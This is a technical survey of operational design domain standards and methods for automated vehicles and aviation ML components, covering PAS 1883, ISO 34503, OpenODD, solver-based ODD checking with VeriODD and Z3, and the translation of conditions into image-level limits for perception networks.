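In fog with a range of 100 metres, light from a car 50 metres ahead reaches a camera at $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%, of its strength. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, which have to travel to the car and back. If the fog weakens the laser at the same rate, only 5% of its light remains after the 100-metre round trip, before any other losses. Radar uses much longer waves and is largely unaffected by fog.

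Different sensors can therefore face very different conditions at the same visibility figure. Khastgir acknowledges that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Even the definition of optical range depends on human vision, because it weights each wavelength by how bright it looks to people.

#### Conditions that have only a name

Many attributes have no measure. Surface contamination may include leaves, oil, mud and rocks, with no indication of how much. Taken literally, an ODD that excludes surface contamination excludes a road with a single leaf on it. Flooded roads and standing water are separate attributes, distinguished by cause. A road floods when more water arrives than the drains can remove, while standing water collects in a dip. Neither attribute specifies a depth, even though depth is what matters when a car drives through the water.

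Khastgir lists mirage as a condition of the road surface because the apparent reflection can affect sensors. But a mirage also depends on the observer's position. One car's sensors may detect what looks like a pool on a stretch of tarmac while those of another car, already driving on that stretch, detect none, so we can't tell whether there is a mirage by measuring the road alone.

Khastgir and ISO both treat all attributes as equally important, so users can't see from the list that "mirage" needs far more work than "rainfall". Making the list machine-readable does not add the missing measures either. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turned the ISO taxonomy into software templates, with lane width as a number between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and lane markings as a set of true-or-false switches for clear, blurred, missing and temporary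 lines. The software can check that somebody has set the switches, but it cannot determine when a worn line becomes a blurred one.

### Khastgir's own examples

The 2020 edition ends with sample ODDs, each written both as a table and as text. They show what can go wrong even when specialists write an ODD.

One sample describes a car for larger roads. It limits how sharply the road may bend, and the text version allows a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]". The radius $R$ is that of the circle that the bend follows, so a gentle bend has a large radius. Curvature is the inverse, $\kappa = 1/R$, and is small for a gentle bend. The author almost certainly meant

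$$\kappa < \frac{1}{500}\ \text{per metre}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad R > 500\ \text{metres}$$

As written, however, the radius must be less than 1/500 of a metre, or 2 millimetres. No road bends that sharply, so the ODD excludes every real curve. A reader might take the "1/" for a typing error and delete it, which would reverse the intended limit.

| Radius of the bend | As written ($R$ < 2 mm) | With "1/" deleted ($R$ < 500 m) | As probably intended ($R$ > 500 m) |
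|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, sharper | outside | inside | outside |
| 800 m, gentler | outside | outside | inside |

The table version of the sample contains the same confusion. An engineer would probably work out the intended meaning, but software that reads the ODD literally would reject every bend. The attribute has a suitable unit, so specifying a unit is not enough to make a boundary correct.

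The other sample comes from the Capri project, which held an off-road trial of automated vehicles at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The table allows snow and standing water on the path at "small depths only", while the text version allows both without mentioning depth. A tester working from the text would therefore treat 30 cm of snow as inside the ODD, and a colleague working from the table would presumably treat it as outside. The table gives no figure for "small", so they could also disagree about 3 cm.

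The Capri versions also differ in that only the text gives limits on rain and wind and the types of road user the vehicle may meet. The text allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" but does not specify the averaging interval or the area, both of which Khastgir requires a few pages earlier. In the hour with the short shower, the vehicle would be outside its ODD by the one-minute average and well inside it by the hourly average. The text also allows wind up to 15 m/s but does not specify whether this is the average or the gust speed.

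Khastgir offers the samples as illustrations, not requirements, partly to compare tables with text as ways of writing an ODD. Tables are easy to fill in but poor at expressing dependencies. The text for the larger-road sample excludes motorways in the rain, an exception that its table has no place for. In the Capri sample, the text omits a condition that the table contains. Keeping both versions of an ODD means checking them against each other whenever somebody edits one.

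### What changed in 2023 and 2025

ISO kept the three branches and most of the attributes below them. It added zones for ports, freight distribution centres and mobile roadworks, snowbanks as a kind of road edge, and lane markings by condition. It also gave ambient air temperature its own clause, where Khastgir had mentioned it only in the same note as hail. In adapting the text for an international audience, ISO oddly changed the unit in one example but not the numbers. Khastgir describes a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, and in ISO's version the limits are 70 km/h and 40 km/h.

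British road terms such as "radial road" mean little outside the UK, so ISO 34503 requires users to define each road type they name and to relate local terms to those on the list. It also makes much of the detailed classification optional. PAS 1883 uses "shall" when it sets out how to classify road types, lanes and edges, while ISO 34503 mostly uses "should at least". This makes the list easier to adapt, but two manufacturers can now follow the standard and still classify the same road differently.

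ISO 34503 is also clearer about who writes the ODD. In the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, "stakeholders" develop and agree on it. In ISO 34503, the developer of the automated system writes it, and it should be compared with the users' requirements before deployment.

For the 2025 edition of PAS 1883, BSI removed the content that ISO 34503 had replaced, explained the grammar of ODD statements in more detail and gave more examples. It also added attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. These additions matter for a network that processes camera images, because a lorry looks very different from a motorcycle.

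According to *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the page where BSI invited comments on the draft, the guide will include detailed examples of how wind and rain vary over time and space, which is the gap in the Capri sample. But the scope on that page excludes test procedures and monitoring requirements, as the 2020 edition did. It also excludes the format of the ODD definition, although a few lines earlier the page lists format as a topic the guide covers. The exclusions match those of 2020 almost word for word, so the exclusion of format is probably left over from that edition.

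### Lists for other purposes

In April 2020, four months before PAS 1883 was published, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020) released a lexicon for describing ODDs. Like PAS 1883, it was meant to give developers and authorities a common vocabulary. It defines variables that manufacturers might use to explain an ODD to public agencies, road operators and the general public. The consortium intended it for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, not privately owned cars.

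The AVSC lexicon has a more modest aim than Khastgir's specification, which sets requirements for a minimum taxonomy and also covers Level 3. A city official and a robotaxi company can use a lexicon to check that they mean the same thing by a term. They may not need an agreed averaging interval for rain for this, but the company's testers need one.

Some users find the ISO list too detailed. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) condenses it so that industry, regulators and journalists can compare systems quickly. The short version drops wind and temperature. It also assumes that a system able to drive on a type of road can handle the lane markings, edges, signs and surfaces usually found there. This resembles the parent rule but is much weaker, because nobody has listed what is usual. For rain and wet roads, the scheme assigns D to systems that need dry conditions and R to those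 that can also drive in the wet, but not in frost. These letters are enough to compare two shuttles in a newspaper article but far too coarse for sorting test drives, since drizzle and a cloudburst get the same letter.

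## Definition formats and automatic checking

No checklist with separate boxes for roads and weather can express the rule "motorways, but not in rain", which also had no place in Khastgir's sample table. Suppose a form has two boxes for road type (motorway, town road) and two for weather (dry, rain). The manufacturer ticks the roads and weather its car can handle, and the ODD contains every ticked road in every ticked weather. Ticking $r$ roads and $w$ weather conditions gives $r \times w$ combinations, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 4. The rule allows three of the four combinations, all except a motorway in the rain, so no set of ticks can express it.

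The form lacks a way to link one box to another. In logic, the link is an implication:

$$\text{motorway} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{rain}$$

Clause 12 of ISO 34503 covers the definition format, the rules for writing down an ODD. It provides for inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements, so a manufacturer can include motorways, exclude snow, and allow something else only when a condition holds. If attributes depend on each other, the manufacturer has to write the dependence in this format. ISO's example car is limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. On a checklist with one box for top speed, the manufacturer would have to enter either 40, which would exclude most of the dry driving, or 70, which is above the limit for rain.

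Clause 12 also covers objective boundaries. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD similarly requires the language to place every situation, including uncertain ones, either inside or outside the ODD. "Light rain" then needs a threshold, so that even drizzle close to the threshold counts as either inside or outside.

Real conditions can be much more tangled than motorways and rain. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), which came out of a British project to catalogue test scenarios, gives the example of a car that cannot use roads with pedestrians or cyclists at night unless the speed limit is below 30 mph or there is street lighting. Written as a formula, this is

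$$\text{night} \wedge (\text{pedestrians} \vee \text{cyclists}) \Rightarrow (\text{limit} < 30 \vee \text{lit})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The more conditions like this an ODD contains, the harder it becomes for a regulator or safety driver to understand.

Checking combined conditions also requires precisely labelled test scenarios. In the catalogue, each scenario has labels such as "right turn" and "roundabout". If a car cannot turn right at roundabouts, a tester might remove every scenario with both labels. But that would also remove a drive in which the car turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout, which it can do. The rule is correct, but the labels apply to the whole drive instead of a single junction. One fix Connected Places Catapult suggests is to label simple scenes that each contain at most one junction.

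### Conditions that nobody mentioned

An ODD never lists every condition, so the format needs a default for those left out. Clause 12 of ISO 34503 provides for a "definition mode", and Connected Places Catapult had already described two modes. A restrictive ODD lists what is allowed and forbids everything else, while a permissive ODD lists what is forbidden and allows everything else, as Shakeri also assumes. A blank restrictive ODD therefore excludes every road, and a blank permissive one includes every road on the attribute list.

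The terms "restrictive" and "permissive" are easy to mix up. Connected Places Catapult reverses its own definitions on the page where it gives them, using "not dirt roads" as an example of restrictive language and "motorways only" as an example of permissive language. ASAM warns that a sentence granting permission sounds permissive in ordinary English but belongs to a restrictive ODD. "Forbidden by default" and "allowed by default", respectively, are clearer names.

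| Condition | Forbidden by default (restrictive) | Allowed by default (permissive) |
|---|---|---|
| On the attribute list, not mentioned in the ODD | outside | inside |
| Not on the attribute list | outside | undefined (Connected Places Catapult); outside until somebody adds it to the list, then inside (ASAM) |

Either mode can describe the same ODD as long as the list of attributes stays the same. If the list has 26 attributes, A to Z, a manufacturer can allow C to Y in one mode or forbid A, B and Z in the other. The choice matters when somebody forgets an attribute or the list grows, as with hail. If somebody adds cloudbursts, which is ASAM's example, an ODD that allows by default will include them even though nobody edited it.

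Forbidding by default fits SAE's definition better, as Connected Places Catapult argues, because a system is unlikely to have been "specifically designed to function" with something its designers did not foresee. ASAM also recommends considering it as the overall default. But if testers use the ODD to select scenarios, adding cloudbursts to the list puts every scenario with a cloudburst outside the ODD and removes it from the test set, even if the car may meet one on the road. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither mode prevents errors when the list changes. It recommends tying each ODD to one version of the list and building a tool that shows users how meanings change when they move to a new version.

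Neither default works for numerical attributes that are left out. If an ODD that allows by default omits lane width, it includes lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car. If an ODD that forbids by default omits lane width, then, read literally, it permits no width at all, so no road qualifies. ASAM therefore advises manufacturers to state numerical attributes under either default.

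Another proposal from Connected Places Catapult is to add an "other" entry at each level of the list. A manufacturer could then explicitly exclude "other junctions" without having to name every unusual junction. This makes the written ODD clearer, but a person or system still has to recognise that the junction ahead is not one of the named types.

### Languages that people and software can read

In 2021, Irvine, Schwalb, Khastgir and two colleagues published a two-part proposal for an ODD language with two levels of abstraction. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes the first part as a human-readable language and the second as extending it with semantics based on SQL, the standard database query language.

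ASAM's concept paper explains how a query can define an ODD. If a table had one row for every possible situation and one column for every attribute, the ODD would be the filter that selects the rows. In one of the two syntaxes ASAM tried, a motorway rule is written "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain", which a city official can read and software can turn into a filter.

The other syntax follows OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's language for test scenarios. ASAM wrote the same examples in both syntaxes, but the versions don't always match. In one example, the text and the OpenSCENARIO version define "too cold" as below 20 °C, while the query version sets the limit at −20 °C. At 10 °C, a car whose ODD excludes "too cold" weather would be outside its ODD under the OpenSCENARIO version and inside it under the query version. These are sketches from an early paper, but they show how easily a limit changes when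 people translate it by hand. Skoglund and colleagues see keeping the content consistent and traceable across formats as the central difficulty in formalising ODDs, because users want to choose among formats.

An ASAM project began turning the concept into a standard in August 2022, and OpenODD 1.0.0 came out on 3 April 2025. ASAM (2025) describes its core as a data model independent of any file format. The model is written in UML, a notation for diagrams of software structure, and defines how taxonomies, attributes and rules relate to each other. Users can write an ODD as YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), as a table or spreadsheet, or in OpenSCENARIO's language, and convert it between these forms. The rules for including and excluding conditions are modular, so an engineer can write the weather rules once and reuse them.

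OpenODD also covers the OD, the TOD and the COD. If a town describes its streets with the same attributes and units that a manufacturer uses for its car, software can compare the two. The concept paper works through such a comparison:

| Attribute | What the city expects | What the car's ODD allows |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | traffic up to 60 km/h | own speed up to 50 km/h |
| Traffic density | low, medium or high | low or medium |
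| Road users | all except lorries | all except cyclists |
| Weather | sun, fog, rain, snow | sun, rain |

ASAM concludes that the car may not drive itself in this city because it cannot handle dense traffic, cyclists, fog or snow. The difference in speed does not matter, because the city's figure describes other vehicles and the car's figure describes the car itself, which only has to cope with traffic doing 60 km/h around it. Software that compared the two figures because both are called "speed" would report a conflict that doesn't exist.

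### Checking a parking space with a solver

Shakeri's specification was a logical formula over attributes, true for every situation inside the ODD. Rafie and colleagues built VeriODD to translate YAML rules into such a formula, $F$, and pass it to the solver Z3. Z3 takes a set of statements about numbers, words and true-or-false values and searches for values that make all of them true at once. It returns SAT ("satisfiable") if such values exist and UNSAT if they don't.

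Rafie and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a parking assistant. Its ODD has three modules, and the first lists the supported conditions:

```
supported_parking_lot_conditions:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    parking_lot_length: > 12 m
    is_curve: true
```

The space must be longer than 12 metres and must lie on a curve. VeriODD translates the two conditions into SMT-LIB, the input language of Z3 and similar solvers, which puts the operator before the things it applies to:

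```
(and (> parking_lot_length 12) is_curve)
```

The second module describes an unsupported combination. The surface has a puddle or snow on it, and the position is on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. The third module joins the other two by requiring the supported conditions and excluding the unsupported combination. With $L$ for length, $C$ for curve, $S$ for surface and $P$ for position, the whole ODD is

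$$F = (L > 12 \wedge C) \wedge \neg\big[(S = \text{puddle} \vee S = \text{snow}) \wedge (P = \text{shoulder} \vee P = \text{partly in lane})\big]$$

Next comes the COD. The space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. VeriODD turns each of these facts into a statement that must hold, adds the statement that $F$ must hold, and starts the solver. The result can be worked out by hand:

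1. 13 is greater than 12 and the space is on a curve, so the supported part is true.
2. The surface is snow and the position is the shoulder, so the unsupported combination is also true.
3. $F$ requires that combination to be false, so $F$ is false.

The four facts and $F$ cannot all be true together, so Z3 returns UNSAT, which means the space is outside the ODD. If the user checks only the supported module against the same COD, Z3 returns SAT, so the conflict comes from the snow and the shoulder, not the length or the curve.

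The example contains a kind of dependence that a checklist cannot express, because snow and the shoulder are each acceptable alone but not together. The rules also allow by default any surface they don't list as unsupported. They list only puddles and snow, so a shoulder covered in ice passes the check. The rules don't show whether the engineers meant to allow that.

Rafie and colleagues evaluated the tool in three ways. They ran it on the parking example and on carmakers' ODDs, which they cannot publish, and report that it worked as intended. They wrote 145 unit tests that compare the translators' output with the expected output. They also timed checks of 10 to 5,000 CODs against the small parking ODD and an ODD with 1,000 variables. They count six variables in the parking ODD, although its translation declares only four.

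Run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of CODs, as expected, because the tool starts a new solver for each one. The result suggests that engineers can sort a large collection of recorded drives this way. It is weaker evidence of how run time grows with the complexity of the rules, since there were only two ODDs. The unit tests are good evidence that the translation does what its programmers intended, at least for the rules they tried. VeriODD does not yet fully follow OpenODD's YAML format, and Rafie and colleagues leave this for future work.

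If the COD gives a value for every attribute in the rules, a solver isn't really necessary. A few lines of ordinary code can insert the values and work out whether $F$ is true, as in the three steps above. A solver becomes useful when some values are missing, or when engineers want to check the rules without a COD.

### When the current conditions are incomplete

Suppose the COD contains only three of the four facts: the space is 13 metres long, on a curve and on the shoulder, but the surface is unknown. Z3 can then assign any value to $S$, and a dry surface makes $F$ true, so it returns SAT even if the actual surface is covered in snow. With the full COD, SAT meant that the space was inside the ODD, but here it means only that the space could be inside, if the surface is suitable.

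This is dangerous if software treats every SAT as permission to go ahead, because a broken sensor that reports nothing would make the check easier to pass. The remedy is to add a second check. Let $K$ stand for the known facts. The usual check tests whether $K$ and $F$ can both be true, and the second tests whether $K$ and $\neg F$ can both be true.

| Known facts (all on a curve) | $K \wedge F$ | $K \wedge \neg F$ | Conclusion |
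|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m, shoulder, snow | UNSAT | SAT | outside |
| 13 m, shoulder, surface unknown | SAT | SAT | undetermined |
| 13 m, shoulder, dry | SAT | UNSAT | inside |
| 13 m, marked bay, surface unknown | SAT | UNSAT | inside |
| 10 m, nothing else known | UNSAT | SAT | outside |

The last two rows show that refusing whenever a value is missing is unnecessary. Under these rules, the surface makes no difference in a marked bay, and a 10-metre space is too short whatever the surface. Only the second row calls for caution, and a careful system would treat it as outside the ODD. VeriODD's documentation describes two checks, whether the rules are consistent and whether the COD matches the ODD, so a user would have to add the $\neg F$ check.

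A missing value in the COD differs from an attribute that the ODD omits. The parking ODD has no rule about rain, so even an exact rainfall reading of 80 mm/h cannot change the result. Only the definition mode could settle that case, by adding "no rain" to the formula when it forbids by default. Both gaps make SAT more likely, but a safety check should err toward UNSAT.

### What a consistent set of rules can still get wrong

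Without a COD, the solver checks whether any situation can satisfy all the rules. If someone adds a rule that the space must be shorter than 10 metres, no length satisfies both limits and the solver returns UNSAT. This check has to come first because contradictory rules would put every COD outside the ODD, and an engineer might think the fault lay in the parking spaces rather than the rules.

SAT is a much weaker result than UNSAT, since one situation that satisfies the rules is enough to produce it, even if that situation could never occur. The sample ODD in PAS 1883 that allowed only bends with a radius below 2 millimetres would pass, because a radius of 1 millimetre satisfies the rule. A solver would find the error only if it were also given a constraint ruling out bends too sharp for a real road.

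One of ASAM's examples has a similar fault. It is meant to let the car drive at up to 80 km/h, or up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The query version correctly forbids higher speeds in heavy fog, but then allows low speeds "except when" there is heavy fog, so it permits no driving in heavy fog at all. The rules don't contradict each other, but engineers could catch the mistake by giving the solver situations whose answer they already know, such as 30 km/h in heavy fog, and comparing the results. This applies the practice of choosing test values near a boundary to the ODD instead of the car.

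Some consistent ODDs are also useless in practice. Connected Places Catapult considers an ODD reasonable only if a vehicle can predict the conditions before it commits to entering them. For example, "multi-lane highways where nobody overtakes" can be written as a consistent formula, but a car joining the highway cannot know whether the driver behind will pull out.

The translation can lose information too. In the parking example, the YAML rule gives a length in metres, but the solver receives only the number 12, and the COD gives its length as 13 with no unit. If another program supplied the length in feet, a space of 13 feet, or about 4 metres, would count as long enough. ASAM's concept paper requires units except for pure ratios, which would prevent this error. The translated length is also a whole number, so 12.5 metres must be rounded to either 12, which is outside the ODD, or 13, which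 is inside. The surface is text that must match exactly. If a COD contained "snowy" where the rules have "snow_covered", the exclusion would not apply and Z3 would return SAT for the snow-covered shoulder, unless the tool had already rejected the unfamiliar word.

Errors of form are easier to catch than errors of meaning. A solver would fail to parse the SMT-LIB listing that Rafie and colleagues print, because its last rule has a stray bracket, but it would accept a wrong number without reporting a syntax error.

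If the rules match what the engineers meant, the solver can prove whether a given set of values is inside or outside the ODD. The proof covers only those values. If snow on the shoulder is misclassified as dry tarmac in the camera data, the solver returns SAT by reasoning correctly from a wrong input. It also returns SAT for a dry 13-metre space with a child sitting in it, because the rules have no attribute for people.

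## From operating conditions to the inputs of a learned component

A solver can prove that a 13-metre parking space satisfies a 12-metre limit, but a network connected to a camera never receives the number 13. It receives an image, which depends on the operating conditions and on many things that no ODD mentions. Let $c$ stand for the attribute values, such as road type and rainfall, and $w$ for everything else that affects the picture, such as the colour of the van ahead, the shape of the clouds and the dirt on the lens. The scene and the camera together turn both into an image:

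$$x = g(c, w)$$

An ODD is a set $D$ of permitted values of $c$. If $W$ contains every possible $w$, the images that the network can receive inside the ODD are

$$X_D = \{\,g(c, w) \mid c \in D,\ w \in W\,\}$$

Requirements-based testing needs this set. But even if $D$ is perfectly precise, nobody can write a rule that identifies the members of $X_D$, because that would take a complete description of $g$ and $W$. One set of conditions can produce countless images, and different sets of conditions can produce the same image.

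### One set of conditions, many images

Suppose testers hold every attribute constant, with three cars ahead on a dry motorway at noon. If each car can be one of 50 models, in 20 colours and 100 positions, there are 100,000 possibilities per car and $10^{15}$ for all three. All these images have the same $c$, so they count as a single case in the ODD.

Unlike the speed limiter's testers, testers of a learned component can't generalise from one member of this class to the rest. A network might detect a blue van reliably but miss a white one against a bright sky.

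The ODD also doesn't specify how often each $w$ occurs, so two fleets operating within it could have very different failure rates if one encounters many more white vans on its motorway. A manufacturer could add vehicle colour to the attributes, but $w$ would always include something else.

### One image, two sets of conditions

The Capri vehicle's ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h. Rain at 9.9 mm/h is therefore inside the ODD and rain at 10.1 mm/h is outside it, but photographs taken at the two rates may look the same.

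Rainfall is an average over time and area, while a photograph records the drops in front of the lens for a few thousandths of a second. Suppose a photograph shows 400 drops on average at 10 mm/h, and that the average is proportional to the rainfall. It is then 396 drops at 9.9 mm/h and 404 at 10.1 mm/h. Because drops arrive at random, the number in a single photograph varies with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{400} = 20$, much more than the difference of 8. In the notation above, there are a $w_1$ and a $w_2$ for which

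$$g(9.9,\, w_1) = g(10.1,\, w_2)$$

Any check that uses only this image must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Averaging over 100 independent photographs would reduce the standard deviation to 2 and make the difference detectable.

Near the boundary, the overlap does little harm to the network's own task, because a car in the picture is in the same place at 9.9 and 10.1 mm/h of rain. The overlap matters more when the two sets of conditions are far apart. For example, light fog and a smeared lens on a clear day can produce the same grey image. If the ODD excludes fog, the car driving in fog is outside its ODD, while the car with the smeared lens is still inside.

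Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define the ODD within the input space as the set of all images that comply with it. They allow checking an image either by the recorded conditions or by its own properties. The two checks can disagree, as the rain example shows, and Dario and colleagues acknowledge that system-level boundaries do not always match boundaries in the data.

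### A second ODD for the learned component

Aviation engineers respond to this gap by writing another ODD for the part of the system that contains the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted SAE's definition to cover the conditions under which "a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to function as intended" (EASA's second concept paper on AI, quoted in Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*). This definition applies to a smaller unit than SAE's, but it still refers to operating conditions, so it doesn't by itself specify which images fall inside the ODD.

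The detailed method is due to come from a joint standard of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. The standard is known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2024, its first public version was due in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2025, the target had slipped to June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides that also mentions about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) presented the draft as a "process standard", but the current title uses the more modest term "considerations".

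The 2025 draft defines an ML constituent as one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit for assurance. The first published version would cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service. It would also exclude the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, and therefore any function whose failure could by itself destroy an aircraft.

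EASA's rules are also changing. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a further consultation, and Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a move towards domain-specific requirements.

The ODD concept behind the joint standard appears in Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They start from an operational domain for the whole aircraft and allocate parts of it downwards, as engineers already do with requirements, so that the system, the constituent and the model each get an ODD of their own. Each ODD consists of parameters, their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often the values occur. The parameters describe

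- the environment, such as air temperature, but also brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors,
- the operation of the aircraft, such as altitude and pitch, and
- the health of the system, such as whether it has to work with a failed sensor.

An aviation ODD that includes health as a parameter can cover a radar that fails on a clear day, a case SAE keeps separate from the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues found that the definitions were consistent across the automotive standards, including an early draft of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. But they considered automotive guidance unsuitable for direct use in aircraft, partly because aviation has stricter assurance requirements and its own established engineering practices.

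### When the inputs are themselves conditions

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that assists during take-off. Its inputs are altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. The constituent's ODD covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet. A take-off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, about 3 metres below sea level, would therefore be inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's. The constituent would have to detect this and use something other than the model.

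In this example, $g$ does little more than copy $c$ into $x$, so the ODD limits the inputs as directly as "0 to 250" did for the speed limiter. Even so, Kaakai and colleagues find several ways in which a pair of numbers can mislead:

| Mach | Altitude | Position relative to the model's ODD | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 ft | on the boundary | edge case |
| 0.4 | −1,300 ft | outside, but at a corner of the constituent's ODD | outlier |
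| 0 | 15,000 ft | outside, although each value is permitted, because no runway is that high | infeasible corner case |
| 0.35 | 2,000 ft | apparently inside, but the true altitude is 20,000 ft and a scaling error removed a zero | inlier |
| 0.3 | 14,000 ft | apparently inside, but the ODD ignores air temperature | novelty |

A range check catches the outlier, and a second, different altitude sensor could reveal the scaling error. The last row is harder to fix because temperature, which is part of $w$, changes which response is correct for the same altitude and Mach number, so no amount of training on those two inputs alone would help. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds to Mach 0.3 as if it were 0.225. (These figures can only be illustrative, because air temperature alone would have to reach about 190 °C to account for that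 gap.)

Kaakai and colleagues point out that a run-time check may be unable to detect data affected by a condition missing from the parameters, because if engineers knew how to detect it, they would already have made that condition a parameter. The system can sometimes detect the effect, when the model's output leaves its permitted range, but otherwise the remedy is to identify the parameters more thoroughly during development.

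### Translating geometry into pixels

For a camera, engineers have to translate each system-level limit into limits on the image. Geometry is the easiest part because known equations describe the path of light from an object to the sensor.

Cappi and colleagues apply this to a system that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in a picture. Aviation standards allow them to describe a normal approach with six numbers:

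| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the runway's centre line | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll (one wing lower than the other) | −10° to 10° |

A corner of the runway at position $(X, Y, Z)$ then appears at pixel $(u, v)$, where

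$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = K\,[\,R \mid t\,]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $[R \mid t]$ describes where the camera is and which way it points. The matrix $K$ contains properties of the camera such as its focal length, and $s$ is a scale factor that increases with distance. An object of width $B$ seen face-on at distance $d$ is roughly $FB/d$ pixels wide in the image, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With $F$ = 2,000, a runway 45 metres wide is about 16 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) and about 97 pixels wide at half a nautical mile. Engineers can project all four corners of the runway from every permitted position to find where in the image a runway may appear and how large it may be.

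The calculation also exposes a conflict in the ODD. Cappi and colleagues require the whole runway to be visible, and they measure distance to the aiming point, which is 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. At the lower limit of 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, the aircraft has already flown over the first 152 metres of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't show all of it. Either they meant to measure from the start of the runway, or the visible-runway requirement excludes the last part of the approach.

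*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach for a ground-based camera that looks for intruding drones. The system ODD covers drones with two or four rotors, 0.5 to 1 metre in size, over towns, suburbs and countryside, from 6 am to 10 pm, in sunny to slightly cloudy weather. For the constituent, these conditions become limits on the image. Objects measure 20 to 400 square pixels, with 95% of them below 100, and are equally likely to appear anywhere in the picture.

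The second requirement specifies how often each value should occur, which road taxonomies do not. This proved useful because 70% of the drones in the first dataset were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on those images might have learnt to associate drones with that area and missed those entering from the side, where early detection matters most.

The size limit shows how easily a translation goes wrong. To check it, Belcaid and colleagues report that almost 95% of the objects are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 square pixels, which is a hundred times the limit of 100. The figures match only if the ODD was meant to give the length of a side. With a fixed-zoom camera, the limits accommodate all permitted drones only if the farthest is at most 2.2 times as far away as the nearest if the limits are areas, or 10 times if they are lengths.

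### Translating weather and content

Weather is harder to translate because its effect on the image also depends on the scene. Cappi and colleagues suggest expressing it as contrast and brightness. Their example of a system-level condition is −5 to 40 °C, in mist or on a perfectly sunny day. Temperature leaves no direct trace in an ordinary photograph, but mist does reduce contrast. With the optical range $V$ from PAS 1883, the proportion of contrast that remains at distance $d$ is about

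$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

In mist with an optical range of 5 km, a runway 3 nautical miles away keeps about 4% of its contrast, and a runway half a nautical mile away keeps 57%. If engineers accept both images by setting the minimum at 4%, they also accept images taken at half a nautical mile in fog with an optical range of only 833 metres. A single contrast limit therefore cannot separate mist from fog. The limit would have to vary with distance, so the aircraft would need to know its distance from the runway before checking the image it uses to measure that distance.

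Cappi and colleagues ask for a justification of every such translation, but do not give ranges for contrast or brightness. Instead, they restricted the ODD to clear daylight because they generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. They passed this limitation up to the system ODD, so the aircraft could use the system only in clear daylight until they added Microsoft Flight Simulator and lifted the restriction.

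Two other restrictions came from the network's task. The network can only pick out one runway, so the aircraft must not be where it could be approaching either of two, which is a problem at airports with parallel runways. The runway must also have the striped markings at its start that pilots call the piano. Cappi and colleagues leave these restrictions to be negotiated with the system's designers, who may prefer to change the system instead.

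Belcaid and colleagues set a numerical limit on image texture by requiring the main patterns in an image to have a wavelength of more than 20 pixels, which covers both clear sky and grass. This limit excludes the coloured static that makes up nearly all of the 640 by 480 input space, because static has less than 1% of its energy at such wavelengths. For brightness, they use V, the highest of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A blue sky and a pale grey one can have the same V, so the brightness limit may accept a completely overcast sky, which the system ODD excludes.

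Images can also satisfy every stated limit without being possible photographs. To move the drones away from the centre and spread them evenly, Belcaid and colleagues surround each photograph with further copies or backgrounds and cut out a random window that contains the drone. But a window can cross the seam between two copies, which can produce an image whose horizon stops halfway across. The image limits are therefore useful for finding gaps in a dataset, as they did here, but they do not define $X_D$.

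Cappi and colleagues describe the content of an image with four lists of what people look for. Primary concepts, such as the runway's four-sided shape and its markings, have to be present. Secondary concepts, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but may be missing. Tertiary concepts, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should make no difference. The fourth list contains signs that the image shows something other than a runway, such as cars on a motorway that looks like one from the air.

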